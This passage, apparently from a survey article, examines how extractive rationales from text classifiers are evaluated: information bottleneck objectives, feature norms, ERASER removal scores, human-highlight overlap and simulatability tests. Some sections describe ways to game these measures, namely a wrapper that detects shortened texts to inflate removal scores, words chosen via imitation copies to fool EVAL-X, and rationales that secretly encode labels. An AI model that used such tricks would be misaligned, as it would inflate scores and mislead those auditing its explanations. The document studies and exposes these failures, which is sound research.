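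These results support the norm as a training signal more than they count against MMI. Accuracy rose along with overlap, from 78.2% to 82.3% on appearance and from 81.7% to 86.9% on smell. N2R's selections therefore also seem to predict the label better, which is the MMI objective. This suggests that the generator got stuck during training, not that the target was wrong. The best results came from keeping the prediction loss.

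### What a large norm shows

N2R bases its central claim on *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, by Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023). They found that as images became less like the training data, for example through rotation or added noise, the norms of the vectors in the later layers tended to shrink. Their proof covers only a simplified kind of network, and they report exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network. N2R needs a different claim, that words with a large norm are the ones the network uses for this label.

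That claim doesn't follow. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) separates a classifier's score for a class into two factors: the vector's direction, which shows how well it agrees with the class, and its norm, which reflects overall confidence. Take a two-class predictor that uses only the first entry of a two-entry vector. The vector (2.2, 0) gives one class a probability of 90% and has a norm of 2.2. The vector (0, 10) gives each class 50%, but its norm is 10, so N2R's generator would select it over the first.

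*Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Chai and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the norm depends on the labels by training the same image network on real classes and on random labels. Even with random labels, the norm distinguished the training images from unfamiliar ones, but it didn't do so for new images of the familiar kind. A large norm can therefore reflect familiarity without any meaningful link to a class.

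Park and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a closely related norm (the sum of the absolute values) equals the highest class score of a classifier implicit in the layer. This suggests a simpler reason why N2R avoids saturation, which is that it may still reward confidence, but measured before the final layer converts it to a probability. When a second clue agrees with the first, the probability rises only from 90% to 98.8%, but the underlying score doubles from 2.2 to 4.4.

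Even among familiar inputs, norms are hard to compare. Müller and Hein (2025) say in *Mahalanobis++* that the pattern of smaller norms for unfamiliar inputs "does not hold generally". They found a strong image classifier whose norms varied widely between and within classes. Two equally good pieces of evidence could therefore get different scores. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) says that unrecognisable images can also strongly activate a network. A generator that maximises the norm is searching for such cases, though it can choose only words from the text.

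These four papers study image classifiers, so they show that the inference can fail, not that it fails in N2R. The predictor has to classify from the selected words, so its high accuracy shows that they contain evidence for the label. It doesn't show that every high-norm word contributes. Testing that would require changing those words and checking whether the prediction for this label changes, but Liu and colleagues report only accuracy and overlap with human annotations. Overlap is a weak substitute because the annotators marked passages about an aspect regardless of which label they supported, and 923 of the 936 annotated appearance reviews are positive. A generator that only recognised descriptions of a beer's appearance would score well on overlap.

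### Minimal or complete

Defenders of compression can answer that saturation is desirable, because once one phrase determines the label, a second is redundant, and a bottleneck is meant to leave it out. *TEFM* (2026), which extracts rationales from structured data such as patient records, defines a rationale as the smallest part of the input that preserves the prediction, and uses a sparse prior to find it. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025), by contrast, lists comprehensiveness among the criteria for rationale extraction.

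The bottleneck can partly accommodate both a reader who needs only one clue and a moderator who needs every insult, because each can choose a different β. Suppose each of three clues carries 10 bits about the review. At β = 0.03, the penalty for selecting a clue is 0.3 bits, and only the first clue adds more predictive information than that. At β = 0.015, the second also adds more than its penalty, and at β = 0.01 all three do. A weak gradient may still keep the generator from finding the later clues, and lowering β only partly solves this training problem.

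Changing β cannot make the information bottleneck select the right description over an equally informative correlate. If the smell and palate descriptions each carry 0.53 bits about the smell rating and are equally long, they score the same at every value of β, and if the palate description is shorter, it scores better.

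## Do removal scores measure faithfulness?

A removal score measures how much a classifier's prediction changes when words are removed from the input. It is a more direct test of whether the classifier relied on the words in a rationale, which neither accuracy nor overlap with human highlights shows. The two best-known removal scores come from ERASER.

### Two drops in confidence

DeYoung and colleagues start from the class that the classifier predicts for the full text. With p as the probability of that class, they define

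sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

Both scores measure a drop in the classifier's confidence. A good rationale has a low sufficiency score, because the classifier makes nearly the same prediction from the rationale alone, and a high comprehensiveness score, because removing the rationale weakens the prediction. The scores share their names with conditions that Yu and colleagues set for a good rationale, but those conditions concern information in the data, while the scores describe how one classifier responds to one text.

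Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for the sentence "It looks pretty gross, like swamp water."

| Rationale | p(rationale alone) | p(rest of the sentence) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pretty gross" | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| "pretty gross, like swamp water" | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.45 |

The short phrase is nearly sufficient, but its comprehensiveness is low because "like swamp water" still points to the same label.

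Papers differ on whether high or low sufficiency is good. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, reverse the subtraction, so a high score is good. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, subtract the drop from 1 and count a negative drop as zero. "Pretty gross" scores 0.05 under ERASER's definition, −0.05 under Hsia's and 0.95 under Metzner's. All figures below follow ERASER, so low sufficiency is good. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives a combined score. The full-text probability cancels out, leaving p(rationale alone) − p(text without the rationale). This score can't exceed 1, and it is 0.10 for the short phrase and 0.44 for the long one.

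Some methods rank words instead of selecting them. For these, DeYoung and colleagues average the drops over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens, and report the scores of randomly ranked words for comparison. On Movie Reviews, the random ranking scored 0.058 for comprehensiveness and 0.330 for sufficiency. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs on altered copies of a text, did better on both, scoring 0.187 and 0.093. On e-SNLI, however, attention weights did slightly better than the random ranking on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487).

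### Systems that pass by design

In the two-network scheme, the predictor's output for the rationale is also the system's prediction for the full review. Assuming the generator isn't run again on its own selection, sufficiency is therefore exactly zero whatever the generator selects, even if that is only a full stop. DeYoung and colleagues reported no removal scores for such systems, only how much their rationales overlapped with human highlights.

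Comprehensiveness isn't fixed in the same way, but a code can still do well on it. Suppose the generator selects the first word for class 0 and the last word for class 1. Deleting the first word from a class 0 review leaves the predictor with the last word but not the first, so a predictor that has learned the code may well output class 1. If its confidence in class 0 falls from 1 to 0, the rationale gets the best possible score on both measures even though it explains nothing.

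We still need to measure whether the complement contains evidence and whether the choice of words reveals the label. Measuring either requires a network other than the system's own predictor, such as the one Yu and colleagues trained on complements.

### Shortened texts are unfamiliar

For a classifier that reads whole texts, the main objection to removal scores is that rationales and their complements don't resemble the training data. Removing words can leave a fragment such as "It looks, like swamp water", and the classifier's confidence may fall because the input is unusual rather than because evidence is missing.

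Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A classifier that had been 76.68% accurate on intact photographs fell to 0.5%. A new network of the same design, trained on photographs altered the same way, reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels held enough information to classify most of the photographs, but the original classifier couldn't use it.

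Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find the usual version of this objection incomplete. They point out that for one particular trained classifier, removing the words clearly caused the drop. Their own objection is that the score misleads people, who expect it to reflect what the classifier learned from data. The response to an unfamiliar input also depends on accidents such as the random starting values of the parameters. In their example, a BERT model learns to judge the sentiment of single words. Deleting the word means replacing it with BERT's mask token, which never occurred in training, so every score depends on an output that the data did nothing to determine.

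The same rationale can also get different scores depending on how words are removed. On short film-review sentences, replacing random words with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing them with the mask token. Cutting words out of the sequence, as ERASER does, lowered the accuracy of a related model, RoBERTa, by up to 4.72 points more than hiding them from its attention layers.

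### What the remedies explain

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is to remove and retrain:

1. An explanation method ranks the pixels of every training and test image.
2. The researchers replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels in all of them.
3. They train five new networks from scratch on the altered images and average their accuracy on the altered test set.
4. They repeat this for other shares. The faster accuracy falls, the better the ranking.

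By this test, three common ways of ranking pixels did no better than a random ranking.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the new networks aren't the classifier that the rankings were meant to explain. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original classifier too. If it doesn't fall, either the pixels didn't matter or others carry the same information. Reviews often repeat information in this way. After someone deletes "pretty gross" from the training texts, a new network can learn to rely on "like swamp water", even if the original classifier never did.

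Hooker and colleagues tested removal with and without retraining on artificial data. Each input has 16 features, of which only four carry information about the label. A ranking that puts the other twelve first should score badly, but removing those features quickly ruined the original linear model's accuracy. With retraining, accuracy held until all twelve were gone. They take this as support for retraining. But their formula gives all 16 features a shared noise term, and a least-squares model can use the twelve to subtract that noise from the other four. The original model therefore probably relied on the twelve. If so, removal without retraining correctly showed that the model used them, and retraining correctly showed that the label can be predicted without them.

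*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that retraining has a further weakness, because the shape of the removed region alone can reveal the class to the new network. For systems that select their own input, Hooker and colleagues advise first masking whatever the model ignores. In the two-network scheme, the model ignores everything outside the rationale, so removing the rationale as well would leave a blank text, and any selection would pass the test.

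Hase and colleagues instead change the classifier's training. For every training text, they add a shortened copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets but made the classifier up to 22.9 points more accurate on shortened texts. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports no such drop on any of 16 datasets with a similar procedure.

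Removal scores were often worse for the retrained classifiers. Hase and colleagues tried up to about 1,000 random rationales per text to find the best-scoring ones. On BoolQ, the best comprehensiveness fell from 0.56 for ordinary classifiers to 0.32 for the retrained ones. On SNLI, the sentence pairs that e-SNLI builds on, the best sufficiency, where lower is better, rose from −0.02 to 0.15. They explain that it is easier to find words that push a classifier's confidence to 0 or 1 when the input is unfamiliar. Some rankings also changed. On SNLI, a search method called Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME for ordinary classifiers (0.12 against 0.20) but worse for the retrained ones (0.31 against 0.27).

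Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy of the classifier on randomly masked inputs, then remove no more of the input at test time than was masked in training. To check their score, they progressively degraded a good explanation method with random changes, so they knew the correct ranking. Their score recovered this ranking better than earlier ones did, whereas plain removal sometimes rated random explanations above ones that matched the known answer. Partial removal may miss redundant evidence, since a remaining phrase can still determine the label.

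| Procedure | Network that receives the shortened input | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| ERASER | The original classifier | That classifier, on inputs unlike its training data |
| Remove and retrain | New networks for each explanation method and share removed | Information left in the altered dataset |
| Training on shortened copies | A classifier that trained on them from the start | That classifier, which has to be the one in use |
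| F-Fidelity | A fine-tuned copy of the classifier | The copy |
| EVAL-X | A separate network trained on random masks and true labels | Evidence for the label |

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) points out that random masks avoid leaking information through the mask's shape. But only a developer can change how a classifier trains. An outside auditor of a finished model has to either test that model on strange inputs or test a substitute model.

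### A wrapper that detects shortened texts

Hase and colleagues' remedy deals with accidental effects of unfamiliar inputs. Hsia and colleagues deliberately exploited such effects by putting a wrapper around an ordinary classifier, which raised its removal scores without improving its explanations.

The wrapper contains a detector, a BERT model that learns to recognise five kinds of input in a two-class task: a full text, the rationale for either class, and the complement for either class. Its training examples come from splitting each training text into the top 10% of words, according to some explanation method, and the rest. The wrapped model then responds as follows:

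- For a full text, it returns the original classifier's output.
- For a rationale belonging to some label, it gives that label a probability of 1.
- For a complement belonging to some label, it gives that label a probability of 0 and another label a probability of 1.

If the detector makes no mistakes, the combined score is exactly 1, the maximum. The table shows the scores on Movie Reviews before and after wrapping. (Integrated Gradients ranks words by adding up gradients between a blank input and the text.)

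| Highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.18 → 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.37 → 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 | −0.05 → 0.77 |

The classifier's F1 on full reviews stayed at 92.4, and the highlights on those reviews didn't change. Yet random highlights on the wrapped model scored twice as high as LIME's on the original one. Comprehensiveness rose most because it had the most room to improve. The original classifier was still 77.7% confident on average without the highlighted words, and the wrapper reduced this to 1.6%. When given only the rationales, the classifier was already 85.8% confident. On BoolQ, the wrapped model with LIME reached a combined score of 1.00.

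The paper reports identical scores for random words on Movie Reviews and BoolQ, although the detector was 85.0% accurate on one and 92.2% on the other, so one of those rows is probably a copying error. The other rows lead to the same conclusion on their own. The wrapper also lowered F1 on full texts by up to 1.1 points on MultiRC and 1.5 on FEVER, presumably because the detector mistook some full texts for shortened ones. LIME also queries a model with shortened texts, so running it on the wrapped model could produce different highlights.

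In a narrow sense the inflated scores are accurate, because deleting the highlighted words does reverse the wrapped model's output. But they don't show how the model handles full texts, which is what a reader wants explained. Scores can also be inflated without a wrapper, because developers who select models by their removal scores, or train directly for them, reward any model that responds in the right way to shortened texts. Training a classifier on shortened texts doesn't prevent the attack either, because a wrapper around it could still detect when a text has been shortened.

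### Typical words under EVAL-X

The wrapper can't affect EVAL-X, which replaces the classifier with its own network. Hsia and colleagues therefore attacked EVAL-X by changing which words were highlighted. They counted how often each word occurs in training reviews of each class. For a new film review, they took the classifier's predicted label and highlighted the words most over-represented under that label. They used nothing else from the classifier, and they call the result an encoding of its prediction.

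| Words highlighted | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

The classifier was 92.5% accurate. Hsia and colleagues count a drop of more than 10% as detection, so by their rule EVAL-X does not detect the trick at ten words or more. The margin at ten words is small, given that the figure varied by about 5.4 points across five versions of EVAL-X.

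EVAL-X probably shouldn't reject these words. Words that are much more common in negative reviews than in positive ones are real evidence of the label, and Chang and colleagues' class-wise game would select them too. Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X to judge evidence for the label, and by that standard ten strongly negative words deserve a high score. But the highlighted words don't show which words the classifier used. It might have relied on a director's name, and any other classifier with the same predictions would get the same highlights. The attack is therefore good evidence that EVAL-X doesn't measure faithfulness to a model. Hsia and colleagues note that Jethani and colleagues cared less about explaining the model than about justifying the label.

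Some encoding does occur, though. In a mixed review, the method shows only criticism if the predicted label is negative and only praise if it is positive, so the choice of side reveals the prediction. Given one word, someone who knows this rule can always recover the predicted label, which is correct for 92.5% of the reviews, while EVAL-X is correct for 61.5%. EVAL-X therefore does expose the encoding in the one-word version. As the list grows, the words themselves come to justify the label, and the gap between the two accuracies closes.

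A second trick is harder to defend against. Hsia and colleagues highlighted words for which EVAL-X outputs the predicted label, regardless of what the words mean to a reader. With direct access to EVAL-X, a single word is enough for a perfect match. Without it, they trained four imitations and combined their votes. One word then scored 84.0% under the real EVAL-X, compared with 89.0% for the system's own predictions. Ten words scored only 80.0%, compared with 92.5%. The words may still include genuine evidence, since several separately trained networks agreed on them. But a generator may be able to exploit EVAL-X's mistakes using only a good copy of it.

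### Whether sufficiency tracks anything useful

If sufficiency measured how informative a rationale is, rationales with good scores should also be useful in other ways. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested this on four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters, using human highlights for six datasets. They compared sufficiency with two measures of usefulness: how well a model could learn to pick out the highlighted words, and how much a classifier improved when training pushed its attention towards them.

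Sufficiency was unrelated to how easily models learned to find the rationale words. BERT tended to gain more from the attention training on datasets with better sufficiency, but with six datasets the correlation of −0.49 could easily be chance (p = 0.33). Kamp and colleagues also compared the tenth of texts with the largest drops in confidence, where the rationale looks least sufficient, with the tenth with the smallest drops. On the task where attention training had helped BERT most, the trained model was, contrary to expectation, right 62 percentage points more often on the texts with the largest drops. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT. The researchers conclude that sufficiency reflects how much the surrounding words affect the prediction, not how informative the rationale is, and propose renaming it "contextual impact".

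The calculation itself may produce part of this pattern. Kamp and colleagues measure the drop in the probability of the true label, whereas ERASER uses the predicted label. In a two-class task, the true label's probability can fall by more than 0.5 only if it was above 0.5 for the full text, meaning the prediction was correct. It can rise by more than 0.5 only if the prediction was wrong. Large drops therefore occur with correct predictions even if their rationales are no better or worse than those for wrong predictions. The new name still fits, since the score compares a rationale with its context and doesn't measure the rationale's strength on its own.

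Metzner and colleagues used sufficiency to filter training examples. Cancer registry specialists had highlighted the evidence for a tumour's primary site in pathology reports, on average about 14 words out of 594. Adding 96,679 of these highlights to the training data raised macro F1 from 0.567 to 0.571 for one model and from 0.597 to 0.617 for another. Discarding highlights with a confidence drop of 0.8 or more gave 0.586 and 0.620. A stricter cut-off of about 0.18 gave 0.580 and 0.610, which for the second model was worse than no filter. Adding the same number of complete reports gave higher scores than any of these sets of highlights, at 0.611 and 0.625. These results are stronger evidence against sufficiency as a measure of quality than as a measure of faithfulness, because a highlight can be faithful to a classifier without being a good training example.

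Even without noise or unfamiliar inputs, the scores can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a small model of four features whose output never falls when a feature is added. They compare three explanations by their two top-ranked features. Rescaled to probabilities, the scores are:

| Top two features | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
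|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The explanation that ranks features 2 and 3 highest does best on sufficiency, and the one that ranks 3 and 4 highest does best on comprehensiveness. A third criterion, infidelity, tests whether the importance values predict the effect of removing each feature on its own. The explanation that ranks features 1 and 2 highest does best on infidelity but worst on both ERASER scores.

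Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement would not settle this, because the scores test different claims. A highlight can mean that the highlighted words are enough for the prediction or that the prediction depends on them, and the choice between these meanings has to depend on what the explanation is for. They discuss American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The official interpretation of the rules forbids leaving out any principal reason, which is closer to requiring comprehensiveness than sufficiency.

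Some researchers still treat removal scores as a measure of faithfulness. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) takes high comprehensiveness as a sign that highlights are faithful to a large language model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls such tests unreliable for these models, partly because a model may answer from what it learned in training rather than from the text.

### What each score can rule out

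A good score is useful when a particular failure could not have produced it.

| Failure | Result that would rule it out | Result that would not |
|---|---|---|
| The highlighted words have no effect on the classifier | Comprehensiveness well above that of random words, for a classifier trained on shortened copies | High accuracy under EVAL-X |
| Evidence for the label remains outside the rationale | Near-chance accuracy for a strong new network trained on the complements | A sufficiency score of zero |
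| The rationale is a code made of meaningless words | EVAL-X accuracy close to full-text accuracy, if the generator had no access to EVAL-X or a copy | Any score from the predictor that trained with the generator |
| The rationale omits a feature that decided which words to show | An EVAL-X log-probability as good as for the full input | High accuracy under EVAL-X |
| A developer has made the model respond differently to shortened texts | None of these scores | High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency |

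The fourth failure shows why probabilities are more informative than accuracy. In Puli and colleagues' three-coin example, accuracy under EVAL-X doesn't reveal the hidden coin, but the judge's probability for the label drops from 0.9 given the full input to 0.7 given the visible coin alone. The resulting sufficiency score of 0.2 shows that something is missing, but not that the missing coin determined the choice.

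## What do human highlights and observers show?

Most papers on rationales rank methods by how much their rationales overlap with human highlights. Unlike a removal score, overlap doesn't depend on how a classifier responds to shortened texts, so a wrapper that detects such texts can't inflate it.

### What overlap can detect

Overlap with human highlights works best on tasks where people can reliably mark the evidence. If annotators mark individual words, a generator that selects only commas scores close to zero. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* calls strong overlap a good sign that a selection is sensible, and says resemblance to human rationales can be desirable even if the network reasons differently. That view is reasonable if the aim is to explain the label in the data. For example, someone who wants the passage about a beer's smell can check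 a selection without knowing anything about the classifier.

Reviews suit comparisons between human highlights and model rationales better than most texts do. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, compared human highlights with the words that four language models gave as evidence for their answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on English sentences from film reviews, but between 0.12 and 0.48 on news articles about forced labour and between 0.12 and 0.24 on claims about the climate. They point out that reviewers write to justify a rating and use clear keywords, whereas journalists report events and may only hint at signs of forced labour. The human annotators also disagreed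 with each other about the climate claims (average pairwise kappa 0.36), so a low score there may reflect the task as much as the model.

*From Plausible to Actionable* objects to using a single human explanation as the standard. When judging hate speech, people with different backgrounds may label the same post differently and give different reasons. A doctor may also spot flawed reasoning in a medical explanation that a layperson finds convincing.

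### Length and tuning

Overlap scores also depend on how much text the generator selects. Suppose annotators mark 20% of the words and a generator selects words at random. Its precision is 0.2 however many words it selects, but its recall equals the share of words it selects. Token F1 is therefore 0.13 if it selects 10% of the words, 0.29 if it selects 50% and 0.33 if it selects all of them. Kappa would be about zero in all three cases because it corrects for chance, which is partly why Brandl and Eberle chose it.

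When researchers call a method unsupervised, they usually mean that its generator never trains on human highlights. They may still use highlights to choose its settings, as Paranjape and colleagues did for the share of sentences to select. The settings then reflect how much text people tend to mark, which can raise overlap with the highlights even if the generator gets no better at finding evidence.

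Tuning and testing on the same highlights adds another bias. If ten settings are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score will be about three points too high on average. A separate test set removes this bias, but the method still uses human highlights to set how many words it selects, even though it learns which words to select without them.

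Training directly on highlights can also make explanations more convincing. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), crowd workers judged that the passages a text classifier selected supported its decisions better when its attention had been trained on human rationales. This is evidence that the passages became more plausible, but it doesn't show that they became more faithful.

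### When the model doesn't reason like a person

The main objection to overlap is that the human marks don't depend on the model. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that a model may rely on image textures or overfitted features that no person would use. An accurate explanation of such a model scores badly, while one that highlights the features people expect scores well. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* with a thought experiment in which a system is replaced by one that reaches its decisions differently, but the explanation is kept. The explanation is as plausible as before, but it doesn't describe the new system.

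People's explanations of their own decisions may be inaccurate. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes experimenters had secretly switched. An annotator's highlight shows how that person justifies a judgment, which may differ from what led to it.

Overlap is also a weak guide to whether people find an explanation useful. Schuff and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA, where a system must answer questions and select the sentences that support each answer. They had 75 crowd workers rate the output of ten systems from the public leaderboard and five artificial ones. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5. In a factor analysis, the overlap scores for the supporting sentences grouped separately from people's ratings of the explanations.

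The correlation between the leaderboard's main score and the ratings also fell over time, and some correlations became negative. Schuff and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it. Each 12-month window contained few of the ten real systems, so the decline is weaker evidence than the low correlations overall.

### Reading a highlight as a reason

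Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that an explanation can describe a system's steps correctly and still mislead, because people attribute intentions to what they see. In a 1944 experiment, participants attributed emotions and intentions even to moving geometric shapes. Someone who sees a highlight likewise assumes the system chose those words for a reason a person would recognise.

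The two-network scheme doesn't guarantee that a highlight is a summary the system made before deciding, or evidence it collected afterwards to support its decision, though a reader might take it as either. The generator may have worked out the label before selecting anything, in which case the selection isn't an impartial summary. The selection also isn't evidence for an earlier decision by the predictor, because the predictor decides only after the selection is made.

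Jacovi and Goldberg call a highlight a "Trojan explanation" if it carries information in a way the reader doesn't expect, such as through its position. To test for this, they trained a network to guess a system's decisions from the mask alone, which shows where the highlighted words are but not what they are. On IMDB reviews, where random guessing gets 50%, the network was right 69.1% of the time for the 2016 method of Lei and colleagues and 54.2% for FRESH, whose final classifier is trained separately. On AG News, which has four topics, the figures were 41.4% and 35.4%, against 25% by chance. They concede that this doesn't prove the systems' own classifiers used the mask. Even when words are selected for their meaning, their positions can reveal the decision, for example if favourable reviews tend to put their verdict first.

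In another failure, the "dominant selector", the highlighted words look like a good reason but aren't what led the generator to its decision. In an invented example, a reviewer of a film about the history of Iran is "only disappointed" that it is so short. The generator, trained to imitate human highlights, decides that the review is negative because of the word "Iran", then selects "disappointed", from which the predictor outputs "negative". A person asked to justify that verdict would probably mark the same word, so overlap with human highlights wouldn't reveal the problem. But changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction.

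They therefore reject plausibility as a goal. People who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right, and a system that learns to persuade will also make its errors look reasonable. As an alternative they propose "predict-select-verify":

1. A classifier labels the full text.
2. A selector picks a highlight that supports this label.
3. The same classifier reads the highlight alone and must give the same label.

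The selector can't have caused the decision, because the classifier had already made it. The highlight isn't meant to include everything the classifier used. A user can also choose words that support a different label and search for the fewest extra words that restore the original prediction. In one example, a classifier labelled a business story about a fault in Siemens phones as science and technology. It would have predicted "business" from the body of the article, but adding "Siemens" from the headline was enough to change the prediction to science and technology.

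The check in step 3 shows that the highlight is sufficient, but not that the classifier relied on those words in the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that a trivial word such as "nice" could pass. The classifier must also read unfamiliar fragments, so they also train it on randomly masked texts.

### The case against opaque selectors

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, go further and argue that a rationale explains nothing unless people understand how the system selected it. They construct a system to show why:

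1. An ordinary, opaque classifier reads the full text and predicts its sentiment.
2. A selector picks the first word if the prediction is positive and the first two if it is negative.
3. A second classifier learns to recover the prediction from the selection.

The system is as accurate as the opaque classifier but no easier to understand. If the selector instead picks the three most positive or most negative words, depending on the prediction, the highlights look sensible, but the opaque classifier still makes the decision. A single network trained to imitate the first two steps has the same structure as any other generator and predictor, and that structure doesn't show whether the generator collects evidence or decides the label itself.

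They compare a rationale with the vector that an image classifier computes before its final layer. Both are condensed versions of the input that determine the output, but researchers rarely treat the vector as an explanation, because they don't understand the network that produces it. The analogy is limited because a reader can inspect and dispute a highlighted phrase but not a list of numbers.

To test whether people can understand a selector, Zheng and colleagues trained two systems, one from Lei and colleagues and one from Bastings and colleagues, on single sentences from film reviews. Each system selected about a quarter of the words. The researchers then replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a near-synonym, such as "story" with "narrative". Human checkers judged that 91 of 100 changes kept the sentiment, and that the original rationale was still adequate in all 91. The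 table shows how often the rationale changed when the prediction stayed the same.

| System | Rationale changed | Share of selection changes at the replaced word |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 22.6% | 78.3% |
| Bastings and colleagues | 33.5% | 29.6% |

Most of the changes involved a single word, and a sentence with several suitable words may have more than one good rationale. Zheng and colleagues also counted any word with a weight above zero as selected in the system of Bastings and colleagues, so a tiny change in weight could count as a change in the rationale. The instability makes the selectors harder to predict, but it isn't evidence of a code.

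In a small user study, graduate students who knew machine learning saw ten examples of a selector's choices before and after a replacement. They then judged which of two highlighted versions was real, and were right 45 times out of 80. Random guessing would do at least that well about 16% of the time. The study therefore gives no good evidence that the students understood the selector, but it has too few answers to rule out a modest understanding.

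Zheng and colleagues agree with Jacovi and Goldberg about the failures but disagree about the remedy. They want the selector to collect evidence without bias before the prediction, and they object that predict-select-verify tests a classifier on unfamiliar fragments.

Researchers who build self-explaining models have responded differently to these criticisms. *This Reads Like That* (2023), which presents a different kind of text classifier, counts the failures described by Jacovi and Goldberg among the drawbacks of the two-network scheme. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents a new two-network system and repeats the common view that such models are more trustworthy than post-hoc explanations. A predictor trained on random masks would defeat the first-word code, but not the selector that picks the three most positive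 or negative words.

### Predicting what the model will do

Another standard is whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour, a property called simulatability. In a counterfactual test, the observer sees the model's answer to one input and predicts its answer to a related one, with and without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran such a test on 18 language models that explained their answers in ordinary sentences:

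1. A model classifies a record, for example by judging whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a real record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
3. A second language model, acting as the observer, predicts the first model's answer for the new record, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model classifies the new record, which shows whether each prediction was right.

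The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of records and five observers, the gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

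Any sensible explanation of the answer might produce part of this gain. Mayne and colleagues tested this by substituting explanations from a different model that had given the same answer. For the Gemini 3 family, the gain fell from 32.9% to 30.2%, and across five families it fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The difference is consistent, but roughly nine tenths of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation.

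The averages also hide serious failures. For the ten models listed, 5.8% to 15.1% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve. The average gain was only 6.0% on such dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on diabetes records. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts and found no gain from the models' ordinary explanations. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak observers but misled strong ones.

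Such a test could expose the generator that relies on "Iran" without highlighting it. An observer who sees only "disappointed" highlighted would wrongly expect the prediction to stay negative when "Hawaii" replaces "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg warn that prediction tests won't necessarily detect a dominant selector, and this one would fail if none of the related inputs changed "Iran".

Using language models as observers saves money but creates new problems. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave observers only the class names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's answers. On several datasets, the observers predicted more than 70% of the classifier's outputs. The classifier got half of the test items wrong, so an observer that always gave the true label would score 50%. To reach 70%, an observer has to reproduce at least 40% of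 the classifier's errors, which can happen simply because the same texts are difficult for both models. Adding explanations changed the observers' predictions little.

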